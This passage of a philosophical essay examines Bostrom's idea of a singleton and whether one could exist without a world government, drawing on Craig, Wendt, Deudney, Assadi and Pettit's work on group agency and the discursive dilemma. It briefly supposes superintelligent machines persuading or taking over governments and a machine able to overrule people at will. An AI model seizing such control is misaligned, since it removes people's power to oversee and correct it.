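# Singletons without a world government: global coordination of goals and decisions

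## What a singleton is

A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top and no rival. The word comes from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) applied it to the long-term future of humanity in *What is a Singleton?*, a short note that is the usual starting point for the idea.

Bostrom holds that world government is only one type of singleton, and that shared values or a moral code could serve the same purpose. If he is right, people who fear a world state may not have to accept one to end arms races.

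His definition requires that "there is a single decision-making agency at the highest level", with two powers. It could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it could effectively control major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Both are abilities, so on this wording an agency that could tax but never did would still qualify.

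The phrase "at the highest level" allows for much decision-making at lower levels. Bostrom compares a singleton to a liberal democratic state, whose citizens pursue their own and often conflicting goals. The definition excludes only a second agency that could defy the first, so whether an agency is a singleton depends on which others are within reach. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or an alien civilisation could reach Earth. Two singletons could exist in the same universe if they were too far apart to affect each other.

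### How the term developed

Part of the idea of a singleton predates the word. In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, Bostrom (1997) asked why astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations spreading through space. One answer he considered, the "strong convergence hypothesis", was that all sufficiently advanced cultures converge on the same decision. Superintelligent machines might bring this about. If there were a sound reason against colonising space indiscriminately, every such machine would find it, and would then either persuade its government or take over from it. Bostrom did not describe these cultures as one agent, but in later work he returned to the idea that separate parties might act alike because they had come to want the same things.

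The word "singleton" goes back to a draft on human evolution that Bostrom circulated in May 2001. It reached print when Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, surveyed the ways in which humanity could die out or permanently lose its potential. An appendix outlines the evolution paper, including its claim that only a singleton could stop competition from eroding the things people value. There a singleton is an organisation with only one independent agent at its highest level. The full paper followed two years later. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, wrote of a single independent decision-making power, which "may be, but need not be, a world government". (The version now online cites works from as late as 2009, so some of its wording may be newer than the paper's date.)

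The 2005 note, which a philosophy journal published in 2006, separated the concept from the evolutionary argument and set out the two powers. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the term to a much wider readership. It defines a singleton as some form of agency that can solve all major global coordination problems. The 2005 note had treated that ability as a property all singletons share, and had given the two powers alongside its definition. The book's definition doesn't mention taxes or territory.

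### The forms it could take

Each of these works lists possible singletons, and the lists differ. Bostrom offers the entries as examples, so a blank in the table does not mean he had ruled out that form.

| Form | 2002 | 2004 | 2005 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic world government or republic | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| World dictatorship | | yes | yes | yes |
| Superintelligent machine | yes | yes | yes | yes |
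| Human mind on a computer, enhanced to superintelligence | | | yes | |
| Stable alliance of leading powers | | yes | | |
| Converged values | | | yes | |
| Self-enforcing moral code or set of norms | | yes | yes | yes |
| Alien overlord | | | | yes |

The republic and the dictatorship are world governments in the ordinary sense. A machine would be a singleton if no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. Bostrom imagines that it might enforce only a few background conditions, such as security, and that people would hardly notice it from day to day.

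The alliance appears only in the 2004 paper, at the end of a war scenario. Bostrom supposes that technologically advanced agents could bind themselves permanently and verifiably to a coalition, perhaps by letting others scan their minds. One coalition wins, and the peace lasts because no member can change sides. He describes the result as, in effect, a global regime that could enforce basic laws on its members. It would need to have no outside competitors and to regulate its own affairs so that nobody inside could overturn its constitution.

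Converged values and the moral code are stranger examples. Values converge when all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures come to accept fundamentally the same goals, and Bostrom counts those goals, together with everyone who holds them, as an "agency" in a broad sense. The moral code tells its followers to give preferential treatment to other followers, so once enough agents have adopted it and can monitor and enforce compliance, outsiders join out of self-interest. Bostrom adds that the code must be prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-oriented behaviour at the level of world society, which a universal rule against theft presumably would not do.

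An outsider could identify who decides under a republic, a dictator or a machine, but no one in particular decides when values have converged or when everyone enforces a code on everyone else. Counting these last two cases as singletons depends heavily on Bostrom's broad use of "agency". We can't tell from the definition alone whether a world of like-minded people is one agent or many agents who happen to agree.

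### Coordination problems

According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems. He gives four examples of such problems. One is arms races, which are costly even when they do not end in war. Another is a race to colonise space in which the competition itself uses up resources, an outcome that the economist Robin Hanson has modelled. The other two are a state or small group that gains a decisive technological lead and uses it against everyone else, and an evolutionary path that leads to a terrible outcome.

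The word "coordination" covers two problems, one much harder than the other. In an invented example, two states, A and B, must each decide whether to build a new weapon. Each cell lists A's result first, and higher numbers are better.

| | B restrains itself | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains itself, A gets 4 by arming and 3 by holding back. If B arms, A gets 2 by arming and 1 by holding back. So A does better by arming whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both arm and get 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both held back. This is a collective action problem, in which each party does best by acting in a way that leaves all of them worse off. Game theorists call this two-player version the prisoner's dilemma. Neither party has made a mistake, and talking alone does not help, because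 a promise to hold back does not change the payoffs in the table.

Choosing a side of the road, by contrast, is what game theorists call a pure coordination game. Suppose two drivers get 1 each if they keep to the same side and 0 if they do not. Left is as good as right, and once each driver expects the other to keep left, neither gains by switching. The drivers need a convention, but it takes little enforcement to maintain.

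Arms races belong with the harder problem. Bostrom cites Mark Gubrud's argument that molecular nanotechnology, the manufacture of devices atom by atom, would give each rival "dominant incentives" to escalate, and in a crisis to strike first. Foresight would not be enough to prevent this. Bostrom points out that people predicted the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, and it happened anyway.

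States can escape the dilemma if the payoffs change. Suppose that a state loses an amount *p* whenever it arms. Arming then brings 4 − *p* against a rival that holds back and 2 − *p* against a rival that arms, so restraint is better in both cases if *p* is greater than 1. If inspectors catch only a fraction *q* of violations, the expected loss is *q* × *p*, which must exceed 1. With a penalty of 3, inspectors would need to catch more than one violation in three. The penalty could come from a world police force or from the other states acting together, and the arithmetic would be the same. A change of values could even make the penalty unnecessary. If A came to care about B's results as much as its own, it would add the two numbers in each cell, and restraint would then win by 6 to 5 against a peaceful rival and by 5 to 4 against an armed one.

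Getting everyone to accept such an arrangement is also difficult. Bostrom warns that banning a dangerous technology in most countries may bring little safety if a few others keep developing it. He also thinks that strategic bargaining could make it infeasible to pay every reluctant state to join a treaty, even where universal membership would benefit them all. Any state whose signature is indispensable has a reason to hold out for a larger payment, and there may be several such states.

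The technological lead is less clearly a coordination problem. A state that gets far ahead and exploits its position gains from doing so, unlike a state caught in a trap it would like to escape. To deal with this case, a singleton would have to stop a powerful actor from acting in its own interest, which is much harder than helping willing parties keep an agreement.

### The singleton hypothesis

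The singleton hypothesis is the claim that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom calls it an open question but thinks it is more likely true than not.

His main evidence is that people have lived in ever larger units over the course of history, from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states, and now also have regional alliances and international institutions. If this trend continues, it leads to a single unit. He suggests this could happen if one agency gained such a lead in artificial intelligence or nanotechnology that it could keep all others from catching up. Or support for a singleton might build gradually as coordination problems grow more serious, perhaps faster after a catastrophe. The League of Nations and the United Nations, which he regards as the two most ambitious attempts at limited world government, each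 followed a world war.

Better surveillance and reliable lie detection would make a singleton easier to build and possibly permanent once built, while widespread cryptography would make the centralised kinds harder to form. Bostrom also allows that people might resist, with good reason, if the drawbacks and risks of creating a singleton outweighed the benefits.

The historical argument seems weaker than the rest. The last items in the series differ in kind from the earlier ones, since a nation state can coerce its members in a way that an international institution generally cannot. The trend has also reversed at times. The United Nations grew from 51 members at its founding in 1945 to 193 today, largely because empires broke up. Because "eventually" sets no date, it is also hard to say what, short of extinction, would count against the hypothesis.

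It is also a broad claim. Either a world dictatorship or a worldwide change in values would make it true, so a probability above one half for the whole hypothesis implies very little about any single form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) describes a narrower prediction by the political scientist Alexander Wendt, who argues that states' struggle for recognition and the rising cost of war make a world state inevitable. Leaving aside rivals beyond Earth, Wendt's world state would presumably be a singleton, though if Bostrom is right about the forms a singleton can take, one might be nothing like that state.

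### States, world government and global governance

Whether a singleton could exist without a government depends on what a government is. The most familiar starting point is the 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, in which the German sociologist Max Weber defined a state as a human community that successfully claims the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force within a given territory. Burglars and security guards also use force, but burglars have no right to do so, and guards have only as much right as the state allows.

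A world government is a body with permanent institutions that makes rules for the whole world and holds the monopoly of legitimate force. Wendt's world state closely fits this definition, since he describes it as a "global monopoly on the legitimate use of organized violence". The international lawyer Richard Falk, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also quotes, sets a stricter minimum: compulsory settlement of all disputes by a third party under law, complete disarmament of states and regions, a global legislature with the means to enforce its decisions, and some centralised leadership.

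Global governance is a looser arrangement for making, monitoring and enforcing rules across borders without an authority above states. Anne-Marie Slaughter, a scholar of international law, describes networks of national regulators, judges and legislators who work with their counterparts abroad, which she calls "regulation without coercion". Any power to enforce such rules comes from the participating governments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political scientist Thomas Weiss finds today's voluntary networks and organisations plainly inadequate to global problems. These networks and organisations are not a singleton, since they cannot reliably stop a great power from arming.

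Weber defined the state by its means because he thought states had pursued almost every imaginable end. Bostrom instead defines a singleton by what it can bring about. So in principle, something could have the abilities of a singleton without the monopoly of force that makes a state.

The difficulty is with his examples of the second power, taxation and the allocation of territory. A tax is a payment that people may not refuse. If everyone's values converged, people might willingly give enormous sums, but those would be gifts. Allocating territory means deciding who may keep others off a piece of land, and the decision has to hold against the losing side. States now do both, and can use force if necessary. An agency that could do both for the whole world, against anyone's resistance, would arguably already be a government.

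## Whether a singleton has to be a government

Bostrom's view that a singleton need not be a world government can be written as an argument with two premises.

1. A world order is a singleton if it has an agency at the top that can solve global coordination problems.
2. An agency can have that ability without standing organs (permanent institutions such as a parliament, courts and police) that hold a monopoly of legitimate force.
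3. So a singleton need not be a world government.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, because a world government by definition has those organs and that monopoly. It is also modest, since one coherent example would establish it, even if no one was likely to build such a thing.

Bostrom does not present the argument this way. In the 2005 note he says every singleton has this ability, but other arrangements might have it too, so the first premise goes beyond what he says there. It fits the definition in his 2014 book better. Anyone who prefers the 2005 definition needs a stronger second premise, that an agency without such organs could also tax, allocate territory and defend its own supremacy.

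### The functional objection

If a few families in a valley decided who could farm which fields, took a share of every harvest and drove out anyone who defied them, a visitor would say that they governed the valley, even if they had no offices or written laws. By the same reasoning, an agency with Bostrom's two powers would govern the world, whatever anyone called it.

Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, makes a similar argument about international organisations. For now they mostly rely on inducements weaker than force. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries to use civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from any it finds to be seeking nuclear weapons. If such bodies ever become able to enforce their decisions directly, Assadi writes, they "will have become a world government". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related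 complaint from the political theorist William Scheuerman that some writers avoid the term "world state" but propose supranational institutions with its core attributes.

The objection seems right about the activity of governing but is less convincing about governments, which are institutions. The families in the valley govern, but a reformer who wanted to replace them would have no office to run for and no court in which to challenge them. People who oppose a world government often worry about particular institutions, such as a global police force or a distant bureaucracy. An order without these would differ in ways that matter to them, though it might also be worse.

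### The case for an authoritative regime

Another objection is that nothing short of a government would work. In *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), Campbell Craig, a scholar of international relations, argues that countries fail to deal with climate change, terrorism and humanitarian crises because each would rather another country paid the cost. He writes that the long-known solution is an "authoritative regime" that can organise a common response and divide the costs fairly. Looser arrangements leave powerful members free to do as they like. The European Union, for example, had common institutions in many fields but could not stop Britain from taking part in the Iraq war.

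This is too strong as a claim about collective action problems in general. Assadi describes a case from the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, agreed to limit the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting places, and each boat then moved one spot along every day. The fishers watched one another and settled their own disputes, with no outside power to enforce the scheme. States sometimes cooperate in a similar way, as when they cut the use of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But cheating on disarmament is more dangerous than taking extra fish, because the state that cheats might be able to destroy the others.

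Craig, in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, argues that a world authority would need a monopoly of "war-making weaponry", because otherwise it could not coerce a nuclear power that broke its laws. His main historical evidence comes from 1946. Early that year, a report for the US State Department proposed international inspection of atomic energy and a gradual transfer of American atomic materials and knowledge to a United Nations commission. President Truman and his advisers would not risk the Soviet Union building a bomb in secret. The plan that the financier Bernard Baruch presented in June let the United States withhold its materials and knowledge until inspection was complete, and denied the Soviet Union a veto over action against violators. Stalin saw this as a plan for American supremacy. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff held that even a 99 per cent guarantee against cheating was not good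 enough.

A simple calculation shows why they might think so. Suppose a state gains *G* if both sides disarm, loses *L* if it disarms while its rival secretly keeps its weapons, and faces a probability *r* of this deception. Disarming is worthwhile if (1 − *r*) × *G* is greater than *r* × *L*. With a 99 per cent guarantee, *r* is 0.01, so *L* has to be less than 99 times *G*. A state that risked being destroyed could easily put *L* higher than that.

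The episode supports Craig's claim that neither side would trust a weak international agency, but it does not show that a world state would have fared better. Stalin's worry about who would run the agency applies even more to a world state, and Craig accepts that countries would reject a world government that one of them dominated. The arithmetic also depends on the chance of undetected cheating, which better inspection could reduce no matter who employed the inspectors. Craig could correctly answer that inspectors cannot disarm a violator once they have found one. But this shows only that someone must have enough force to do so, and a world government is one candidate.

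### Four marks of government

The word "government" implies four features that an order could have separately. The first is the monopoly of force in Weber's definition of a state. A government also has standing organs, which outlast the people who serve in them. It claims authority, which means it tells people they have a duty to obey as well as a reason to fear disobeying. And it can make rules on any subject it chooses. Some proposals separate these features. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Thomas Pogge wants central organs that could enforce law in some areas, while states would keep the final say in others.

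The table applies the four marks to one real order and two of Bostrom's imagined ones.

| | Monopoly of force | Standing organs | Claimed authority | General power to make rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States under the Articles of Confederation | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Machine that enforces background conditions | In effect | The machine itself | Not necessarily | Has the ability but need not use it |
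| Permanent alliance of leading powers | Held jointly | Not necessarily | Over its members | Not necessarily |

From 1781 to 1789 the thirteen American states operated under the Articles of Confederation. They had a permanent Congress and had promised to abide by its decisions on the matters they had assigned to it. They kept their own militias, but the Articles forbade them to go to war without the consent of Congress unless they were under attack. Assadi finds it unclear whether they formed one state or many by Weber's definition.

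Congress could not tax. It asked the states for money, and they often failed to pay. An amendment to let it collect a duty on imports needed the consent of all thirteen states, and Rhode Island refused. But Congress had some success in allocating territory. In 1782 a court set up under the Articles awarded the Wyoming Valley, which both Connecticut and Pennsylvania claimed, to Pennsylvania, and in 1787 Congress laid down how new states would form north of the Ohio River. So a body can have some control over the allocation of territory without being able to tax, although Bostrom gives both as examples of control over a domain.

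A worldwide confederation of this kind would have standing organs and a claim to authority, two of the four marks, but it would not be a singleton because its members could defy it. The way the confederation ended supports Craig's view. When indebted farmers in western Massachusetts rebelled in 1786, the local militia refused to suppress them, and the resulting alarm helped build support for a stronger central government.

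Bostrom's machine, by contrast, would have great power but almost none of the usual features of a government. Bostrom warns against assuming that it would have the habits of a large human bureaucracy, such as rigidity or a tendency to expand its own powers. It might only make certain acts impossible, without imposing a duty to avoid them. If nobody knew that the machine existed, nobody could regard its force as legitimate, so it would not meet Weber's definition of a state. The machine is the clearest example of a singleton that is not a world government in the ordinary sense, although Bostrom describes its possible work as "minimal governmental tasks".

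The example may not comfort people who fear a world government. The philosopher Philip Pettit understands freedom as protection from others' arbitrary power to interfere in one's life. On that view, people living under a machine that could overrule them at any time are not free, even if it never does.

Bostrom's 2004 paper describes an alliance in which the leading powers bind themselves so firmly that none can defect. It would need no central army and perhaps no permanent staff, but it might still have a monopoly of force. In *Why a World State is Inevitable*, Alexander Wendt says such a monopoly exists when those who control organised violence cannot act independently of one another and always operate as a "team", regardless of who owns the weapons. Bostrom's alliance would meet that test because its members could not break away. Any member of an ordinary alliance might leave or fight a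 war of its own, so that alliance would have no such monopoly and would not be a singleton. If outsiders obeyed the permanent alliance only out of fear, its rule over them would be closer to an occupation than a government.

So the second premise holds, but only in a limited form. An agency could apparently solve global coordination problems without permanent institutions, a claimed right to obedience or laws on every subject, but these cases do not show that it could do so without superior force. The machine and the alliance can both overpower anyone who resists, and the confederation, which could not, struggled even to pay its debts. Bostrom's other two examples, converged values and a self-enforcing code, would have to show that force can be dispersed much further or is hardly necessary.

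### Wendt's world state

Wendt builds on Weber and identifies four aspects of a state: a monopoly of force, legitimacy, sovereignty (the exclusive right to enforce the law) and the ability of its members to act consistently as a single agent. For the whole world to become a state in this sense, countries would have to stop regarding each other as physical threats and expect to settle their disputes peacefully. They would also have to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, and have a procedure for making binding and legitimate decisions about using their combined force. The last requirement is the most demanding, because countries would give up their sovereignty over security and could no longer choose whether to cooperate.

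This world state could still be very decentralised. Countries could keep control of their cultures, economies and local politics. They could also keep their armies, which would carry out enforcement operations under contract, perhaps as NATO's members do. Wendt adds that the world state would not even need a "government" in the sense of a unitary body with one leader whose decisions are final. Broad public deliberation could replace command by one person, provided that it produced binding choices. He thinks the European Union is close to meeting his requirements within its own region, and that a completed version of it on a global scale would be a world state.

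Wendt considers whether his definition of a world state is too strict. Without the requirement of a monopoly of force, one might say that the United Nations was already a world state. He keeps the requirement because of "unauthorized violence by rogue Great Powers". As long as a great power can go to war without answering to anyone, he expects the international system to remain unstable and to keep developing until a world state ends such violence.

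Wendt's concession gives Bostrom little support, because many existing governments have no single leader whose decisions are final. Switzerland, for example, has a council of seven. A world order with a monopoly of legitimate force and a way of making binding decisions would have a government in the ordinary sense, even if it had no president.

### Deudney's negarchy

The political scientist Daniel Deudney makes a more radical proposal. In *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, Deudney (2024) explains that some people who believe nuclear weapons require a revolution in world order want a world state. Others reject any state-like world institution because it could become a totalitarian despotism that would be hard to check. In his own work, Deudney tries to show how this revolution could happen without such an institution.

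His answer is an order he calls negarchy. A Carnegie Council review of his book *Bounding Power* distinguishes it from anarchy, which is the absence of authoritative order, and hierarchy, which is order through subordination. In a negarchy, order comes mainly from restraints that the members place on one another.

In *The Philadelphian system* (1995), Deudney gives the American Union, from the drafting of the Constitution in 1787 to the outbreak of the Civil War in 1861, as a historical example. He argues that it was neither a real state, because it had no monopoly on legitimate violence, nor a system of separate states, because its members had too little autonomy. Defending the Constitution in 1788, James Madison described how state militias could restrain the federal government. He estimated that the country could support a federal army of at most 25,000 or 30,000 men, who would face nearly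 half a million militiamen.

The Union could nevertheless tax. In 1794, when farmers in western Pennsylvania took up arms against a federal duty on whiskey, President Washington called out about 13,000 militiamen from four states, and the revolt collapsed. This is good evidence that an authority can enforce a tax with troops it mostly borrows. It is weaker evidence that a singleton can exist without a government, since most people would call the Union's president, Congress and federal courts a government. The way the arrangement ended is also discouraging, because when eleven states seceded, the Union had to conquer them to survive, and a union of nuclear powers could not safely attempt that.

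Deudney thinks a world order could avoid hierarchy more easily than a country can, because it would have no foreign enemies, barring an attack from space. As *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* explains, rulers have often used outside threats to justify conscription, martial law and the suppression of dissent. A world authority could not plausibly use that excuse. In a later version of the proposal, which Craig quotes, Deudney describes an arms control regime so important that even the most powerful states would depend on it for security. He thinks such a world would no longer be anarchical but would still not have a "hierarchical world state".

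Craig asks whether the United States, Russia or China would give up its weapons to a regime it did not control. He expects that in practice the United States would have to lead such a regime and that the others would refuse to join. He also asks how the regime could avoid becoming hierarchical. Nuclear weapons are small and easy to hide, and a single concealed arsenal could be a mortal threat, so the regime would need substantial powers to search for them and to act against anyone who had them.

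The doubt about whether countries would join applies equally to Craig's own world state. The doubt about hierarchy is more damaging to Deudney. If officials could point to hidden weapons, they would have an excuse for emergency powers, and the absence of foreign enemies was supposed to remove that excuse. Deudney could reply that countries might inspect one another and act together against a violator, with no central force. But this would face the same difficulty as in 1946, when neither side would accept even a small chance of being deceived.

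### How much of the dispute is verbal

Assadi divides the possibilities differently from Bostrom. He describes what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His historical example is farming, which spread even though early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than hunter-gatherers, because it supported larger populations, which tended to win fights over land.

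Assadi names three conditions that might prevent such a future. The first is a world government. The second is strong multilateral coordination, in which independent powers work together to stop acts that competition would otherwise reward. The third is a strong defensive advantage, which would let a community ignore its rivals because they could not conquer it. This third condition would not produce a singleton, because it would leave many independent agents with no need to coordinate.

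The two classifications clash over strong multilateral coordination. Assadi treats it as an alternative to world government. Bostrom would presumably count it as a singleton if it could hold against any member and covered every major coordination problem. An agreement on a single technology would not qualify. Assadi says that the boundary between coordination and government may be fuzzy, and that he would not know how to classify a worldwide version of the Articles of Confederation.

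For some purposes, it makes no difference whether such a confederation is classed as a world government or as strong coordination without one. Assadi multiplies the chance that there will be no world government by the chance that, without one, there will be no strong coordination either, and then by the chance that defence will not have a strong advantage. If an evolutionary future is unavoidable when all three are absent, the product is its minimum probability. In an invented example, the chance of a world government is 30 per cent and, if there is none, the chance of strong coordination is 20 per cent. The chance of having neither is then 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 per cent, and strong coordination without a world government accounts for 14 per cent of all outcomes. If half of these are confederations that another reader would call world governments, then for that reader the chance of a world government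 rises to 37 per cent and, if there is none, the chance of strong coordination falls to one in nine. The chance of having neither is 0.63 × 8/9, which is still 56 per cent.

Writers also apply different labels to the same proposal. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* praises *Bounding Power* as the fullest vision yet of "formal world government". In his later essay, Craig treats the same book as the main rival to a world state, and quotes Deudney's description of his goal as a nonhierarchical "world federal government". Suppose the nuclear powers put their remaining weapons under joint control, so that none could fire without the others, and agreed to use their national armies against any violator. Writers could agree about who held the weapons and how the powers made decisions, but still label the arrangement differently. Wendt could call it a world state if everyone accepted it as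 legitimate, Deudney could call it a negarchy, Assadi might call it strong multilateral coordination, and for Bostrom it could be a singleton.

Craig and Deudney would still disagree about what happened next. Craig would expect a member to cheat, and the rest either to fail to stop it or to build a central authority that could. Deudney would expect the mutual restraints to hold. Agreeing on a definition wouldn't settle this, and there is little evidence to go on, since no country has yet handed its nuclear weapons to an international body. Wendt's view that looser arrangements are only a stage on the way to a world state is a similar prediction. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on who is right, because it requires only that a singleton without a government is possible. But ending arms races without a world government would also require the arrangement to last.

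## When world society acts as one agent

A permanent alliance or a worldwide moral code would be a singleton only if it amounted to a single decision-making agency. According to Pablo, who created the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on singletons, humanity would have to "behave roughly like a coherent agent". To apply that test to billions of people, we need to know what an agent is and how closely humanity must resemble one.

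### What makes a group an agent

*Five elements of group agency* (Pettit, 2023) describes an agent as something that pursues a goal flexibly, guided by some representation of its surroundings. A sunflower turns to follow the sun, but it is not an agent, because it copes with only one kind of change. A robot that stands fallen cups and bottles upright on a table is a basic agent, because it registers the size and position of each object and adjusts its movements to suit.

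Pettit and the political philosopher Christian List have extended this idea to groups. Anne Schwenkenbecher summarises their conditions in *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations* (2013). A group agent represents the world, forms goals for changing it, and acts on it. It is rational, meaning roughly that its beliefs and aims fit together and guide what it does. It does all this robustly rather than by accident. States and companies usually qualify.

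Robustness is the hardest condition for a world society to meet. If every government happened to want peace in the same year, the world would behave for that year as if one agent had decided against war, but nothing would settle what happened when a government changed its mind. Pettit's example is a group of strangers on a beach who form a human chain into the water to save a drowning child. They share a goal and act together, but we can only guess what the individuals might have worked out if they had had a life raft, or if the child had been on a crumbling cliff. They have no "plan, as it were, for making plans". The nuclear powers would be in the same position if they joined forces once to deflect an asteroid and then stopped cooperating.

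Pettit also argues that people, unlike ants or bees, form a group agent only by knowingly going along with it. They need not do so voluntarily. A worker who takes a job to avoid starving still helps make up the company. A world society that relied on fear could therefore be as much an agent as one that relied on consent, and whether its members had equal political rights would be a separate matter.

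To act as one agent, a group needs both goal-formation, the process by which it forms its own goals, and decision-making, the process by which it chooses and carries out actions that serve those goals. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, nearly every country accepted the goal of holding global warming well below 2°C, but they have no common procedure for reaching it, since each country decides for itself how far to cut its emissions. The Bank of England has a decision-making procedure, in which a committee of nine votes on the interest rate that should meet the inflation target, but it doesn't form that goal itself because the government sets the target.

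Bostrom's definition mentions only decision-making. If a world body worked like the Bank's committee and others could change its target whenever they liked, those others would be the agency at the highest level. If no one could change the target, the body might be a singleton with an aim it had not chosen, just as a superintelligent machine might serve the aim its designers gave it. A society of many peoples has no designer to supply its aims, so it would need a process for choosing them as well as one for making decisions.

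### The discursive dilemma

A group with an agreed aim and a fair vote can still fail to form a coherent view. Suppose three blocs of states have promised to ban a new technology if it is dangerous and a ban is enforceable, and otherwise to allow it. Each bloc answers three questions, and the majority decides each one.

| | Is the technology dangerous? | Is a ban enforceable? | Should we ban it? |
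|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bloc B | Yes | No | No |
| Bloc C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each bloc has reasoned correctly from its own premises, but the majority view is inconsistent because it affirms both conditions for a ban and rejects the ban. This is the discursive dilemma, which *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit 2003) presents as a general version of a paradox that legal scholars had found in jurisprudence. The blocs all apply the same rule and differ only about the facts, so a world whose values had converged could face the same problem.

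The dilemma need not be rare. If each bloc is equally likely to hold any of the four possible combinations of answers to the first two questions, the dilemma arises in 6 cases out of 64, or about 9 per cent. Under the same assumption, it arises in about one case in four for an assembly of 193 members, because separate majorities often affirm the two premises but a single majority very rarely affirms both. Real opinions cluster, which could make the dilemma more or less frequent.

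In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no voting rule with three attractive features can always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgements. Such a rule would accept any consistent set of views that members might hold, give all members equal weight, and settle every proposition in the same way, by looking only at members' views on that proposition. A group that wants consistency therefore has to give up completeness or at least one of these features, and the usual procedures differ in what they give up.

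| Procedure | Result in the example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the premises and derive the conclusion | Ban | Two of the three blocs oppose the ban |
| Vote only on the conclusion | No ban | The group has no view about danger or enforcement |
| Vote in sequence, with earlier answers binding later ones | Depends on the order | Whoever sets the agenda can pick the outcome |
| Require more than two thirds for any answer | No answer to any question | The group cannot act |
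| Let one bloc answer every question | Whatever that bloc thinks | The others have no say |

Voting on the premises gives the group reasons for its decision, but it also rewards dishonesty. Bloc B thinks the technology is dangerous but opposes a ban as unenforceable. If it pretends to think the technology is safe, the group votes that the technology is safe and the ban fails. That is now the group's official judgement, although two of the three blocs believe the technology is dangerous. Any later decision that relies on it will start from a mistake.

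A vote on the conclusion alone removes that opportunity, but it gives the blocs little guidance for later decisions. If they must decide the next month whether to pay for research into making the technology safer, they will have no collective view on whether it is dangerous.

The two-thirds rule prevents contradiction. If more than two thirds of members affirmed each premise and more than two thirds rejected the ban, fewer than a third would dissent on each question. At least one member would then have to hold all three views, which no consistent member does. But the rule can leave questions undecided. If seven of ten states thought the technology dangerous and seven thought a ban enforceable, but only four thought both, the group would accept both premises. Yet neither the four votes for a ban nor the six against it would be enough to settle the question.

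List and Pettit also describe a procedure in which members take a preliminary vote, look for contradictions and then decide together which answer to reverse. This keeps everyone involved, but it takes time, and the group may assert something that most of its members deny. Pettit thinks any group that declares purposes is bound to impose consistency at the group level in some such way. A world society that became coherent this way could act on a view of the facts that most people rejected, even without a dictator or fraud.

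### Coordination without a common goal

When frost destroys part of Brazil's coffee crop, the price rises, drinkers buy less and growers elsewhere plant more. Millions of people adjust to an event that most of them have never heard of. This looks like the flexibility of an agent, but it is hard to say what goal it serves. Growers want income and drinkers want coffee, and the price system satisfies these wants only as far as people can pay.

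In *Abilities and Obligations*, the philosopher Stephanie Collins uses Carol Rovane's account of group agency to distinguish group agents from other groups. On that account, a group agent exists when there is a commitment to reach a consistent, interlocking set of beliefs and preferences for the group as a whole, even if the group has not yet succeeded. People who trade in a market have no such commitment. They can produce results that many of them dislike, such as factory farming, and the market as a whole has no process for reconsidering those results. A price system also cannot protect its own position. In 1942, for example, nothing in the price system could prevent the United States government from stopping the production of cars for civilians and starting to ration sugar.

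A singleton could still have markets. Assadi distinguishes competition that someone set up for a purpose from competition that emerged on its own. A world agency that let buyers and sellers set the price of coffee because this worked well would still have made a decision, as long as it could reverse that decision.

Internet routing is closer to the borderline. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, each of which announces to its neighbours the addresses it can reach. Operators set their own rules for choosing among routes, and usually favour cheap ones. If a cable breaks, the affected networks withdraw the routes that used it, their neighbours switch to others, and traffic soon flows around the break. By the standard of Pettit's robot, one might call this a very simple agent with the goal of delivering traffic.

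In February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube within Pakistan and accidentally announced to networks abroad that it could reach YouTube's addresses. A larger provider passed the announcement on, and for about two hours much of the world's YouTube traffic went to Pakistan and was lost. The internet's routing protocol was working as designed, and human engineers had to recognise the error. The routing system has no way to form a new goal, and its members can leave, as Egypt's government did in January 2011 when it cut off almost the whole country.

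Crowds often have a common goal but no procedure for making group decisions. Collins gives the example of a spontaneous mob that storms the US Capitol, which no member could do alone. Once inside, a mob has no settled way to choose what to do next. Even a well-organised rescue may lack such a procedure. Schwenkenbecher imagines five passers-by at a car accident. Two secure the road while one calls for help and two pull out the driver and give first aid. They divide the work sensibly, but they have no rules for reaching decisions as a group, and the group disbands when the ambulance arrives.

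Collins's examples also show a gap in Bostrom's definition. She argues that groups can have abilities without being agents, because an outcome may depend on how the actions of many people combine, and because different people could fill the same roles. For instance, humanity is able to make the Earth uninhabitable. By the same reasoning, humanity is already able to end every arms race and redraw every border, since it would do so if enough people played their parts. If such abilities were enough, the present world would be a singleton, so Bostrom's two powers have to belong to something that can decide to use them.

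### Whether humanity can have obligations

Philosophers have debated whether humanity is an agent mainly by asking whether it can have moral duties. If everyone has a right to enough food, someone should have a duty to provide it, but no existing person or institution seems able to feed the whole world. In *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection* (2010), Bill Wringe suggests that the duty falls on all the world's rational agents together, as an "obligation-bearer of last resort". The agency objection is that only agents can have duties and humanity is not an agent.

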